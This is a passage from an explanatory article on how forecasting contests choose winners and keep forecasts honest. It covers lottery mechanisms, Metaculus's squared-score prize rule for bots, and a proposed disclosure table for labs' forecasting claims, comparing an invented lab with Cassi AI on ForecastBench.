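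Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes can make honesty strictly the best policy. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. On a single question, each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the gap between their score and the others' average. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning by answering honestly and 49.4% by answering 95%.

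A contest with many independent questions can run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this almost surely picks the best forecaster, but the number needed can be very large. If two forecasters differ by 0.010 in average Brier score, the better one wins about 58% of contests with 400 questions, and it takes about 27,000 questions to reach 95%. Comparing total scores over 400 questions would pick the better one 99.9% of the time, if the difference between their scores on each question has the usual standard deviation of 0.065.

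Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, accept approximate honesty instead, where reporting a forecast too far from one's belief is a losing strategy. One such method draws the winner at random, with chances that grow exponentially with total score. The growth rate sets the balance between picking the better forecaster and keeping forecasts honest. At a rate of 0.5, the better of the same two forecasters wins about 86% of the time over 400 questions. If the rival's forecast is ten points away, no one could gain by moving a 70% forecast more than about two points. In a field of hundreds, the many weak entrants would together have a large chance of winning, so Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping low scorers before the draw. They note that contests rarely use any of these mechanisms.

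Metaculus instead divides prize money in proportion to the square of each contestant's summed peer scores, with nothing for negative sums, according to its *Scores FAQ*. In spring 2026 the top two bots had sums of 5,442 and 5,293, so by this rule the first would earn only 6% more than the second. The tenth would earn nearly half as much as the first. Contestants therefore have little reason to exaggerate their forecasts just to finish first.

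Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, not the average. As a result, two bots with 51 and 137 scored questions finished 41st and 21st in spring, although their averages would have put them in the top five. Prizes depend on the square of the sum, which still rewards luck slightly, because the expected square of an uncertain sum is the square of its mean plus its variance. The variance adds about 1% to the spring winner's expected prize, but it accounts for about half the expected prize of a bot whose expected sum is no larger than its standard error. Metaculus acknowledges that contestants near zero could gain a tiny amount by exaggerating their forecasts, and calls the rule "effectively proper" for the top quartile. The formula doesn't correct the inflation of the winner's score, and the publicity still goes mostly to whoever finishes first. ForecastBench mentions no prize money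 in its invitation to developers, but asks whose model will be the first to match the superforecasters.

### A minimal report

A lab could publish ten facts with any forecasting claim without revealing its prompts or waiting for leaderboards to change their rules. The table lists these facts for an invented lab and for Cassi AI's market-question result on ForecastBench, as of August 11, 2026.

| Fact | Invented lab | Cassi AI |
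|---|---|---|
| Version and date frozen | Version 51, March 1, 2026 | Entry of May 10, 2026 |
| How the lab chose it | Best of its variants on 400 resolved questions | Not published |
| Variants scored, including discarded ones | 50, with edges correlated at about 0.8 | Private number not published |
| Other public entries in the comparison | None | 526, about 90 of them not clearly worse than the market |
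| Edge when chosen | 0.010 | 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040) |
| Edge after correcting for selection | 0.007, if all variants were equally good | About 0.002 to 0.012, depending on the assumed spread of skill |
| Number of independent trials at which the edge stops being significant | 50 | 13 |
| New questions scored after the choice | 240, worth about 200 independent ones | Not published separately |
| Edge on those questions | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.015) | Not published separately |
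| Where to download the forecasts | Public file with outcomes and market prices | ForecastBench's public files |

The invented lab should put the edge of 0.006 in its headline and add that the interval includes zero. It could not claim to have beaten the market. The public files would let outsiders calculate two facts missing for Cassi: the number of questions that resolved after July 16 and the edge on those questions.

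Outsiders can't check how many variants a lab tried. But the hypothetical lab would gain little by lying about that number, because its claim is based on 240 questions it didn't use to choose a variant. If a lab has no such questions, readers have to trust its count.
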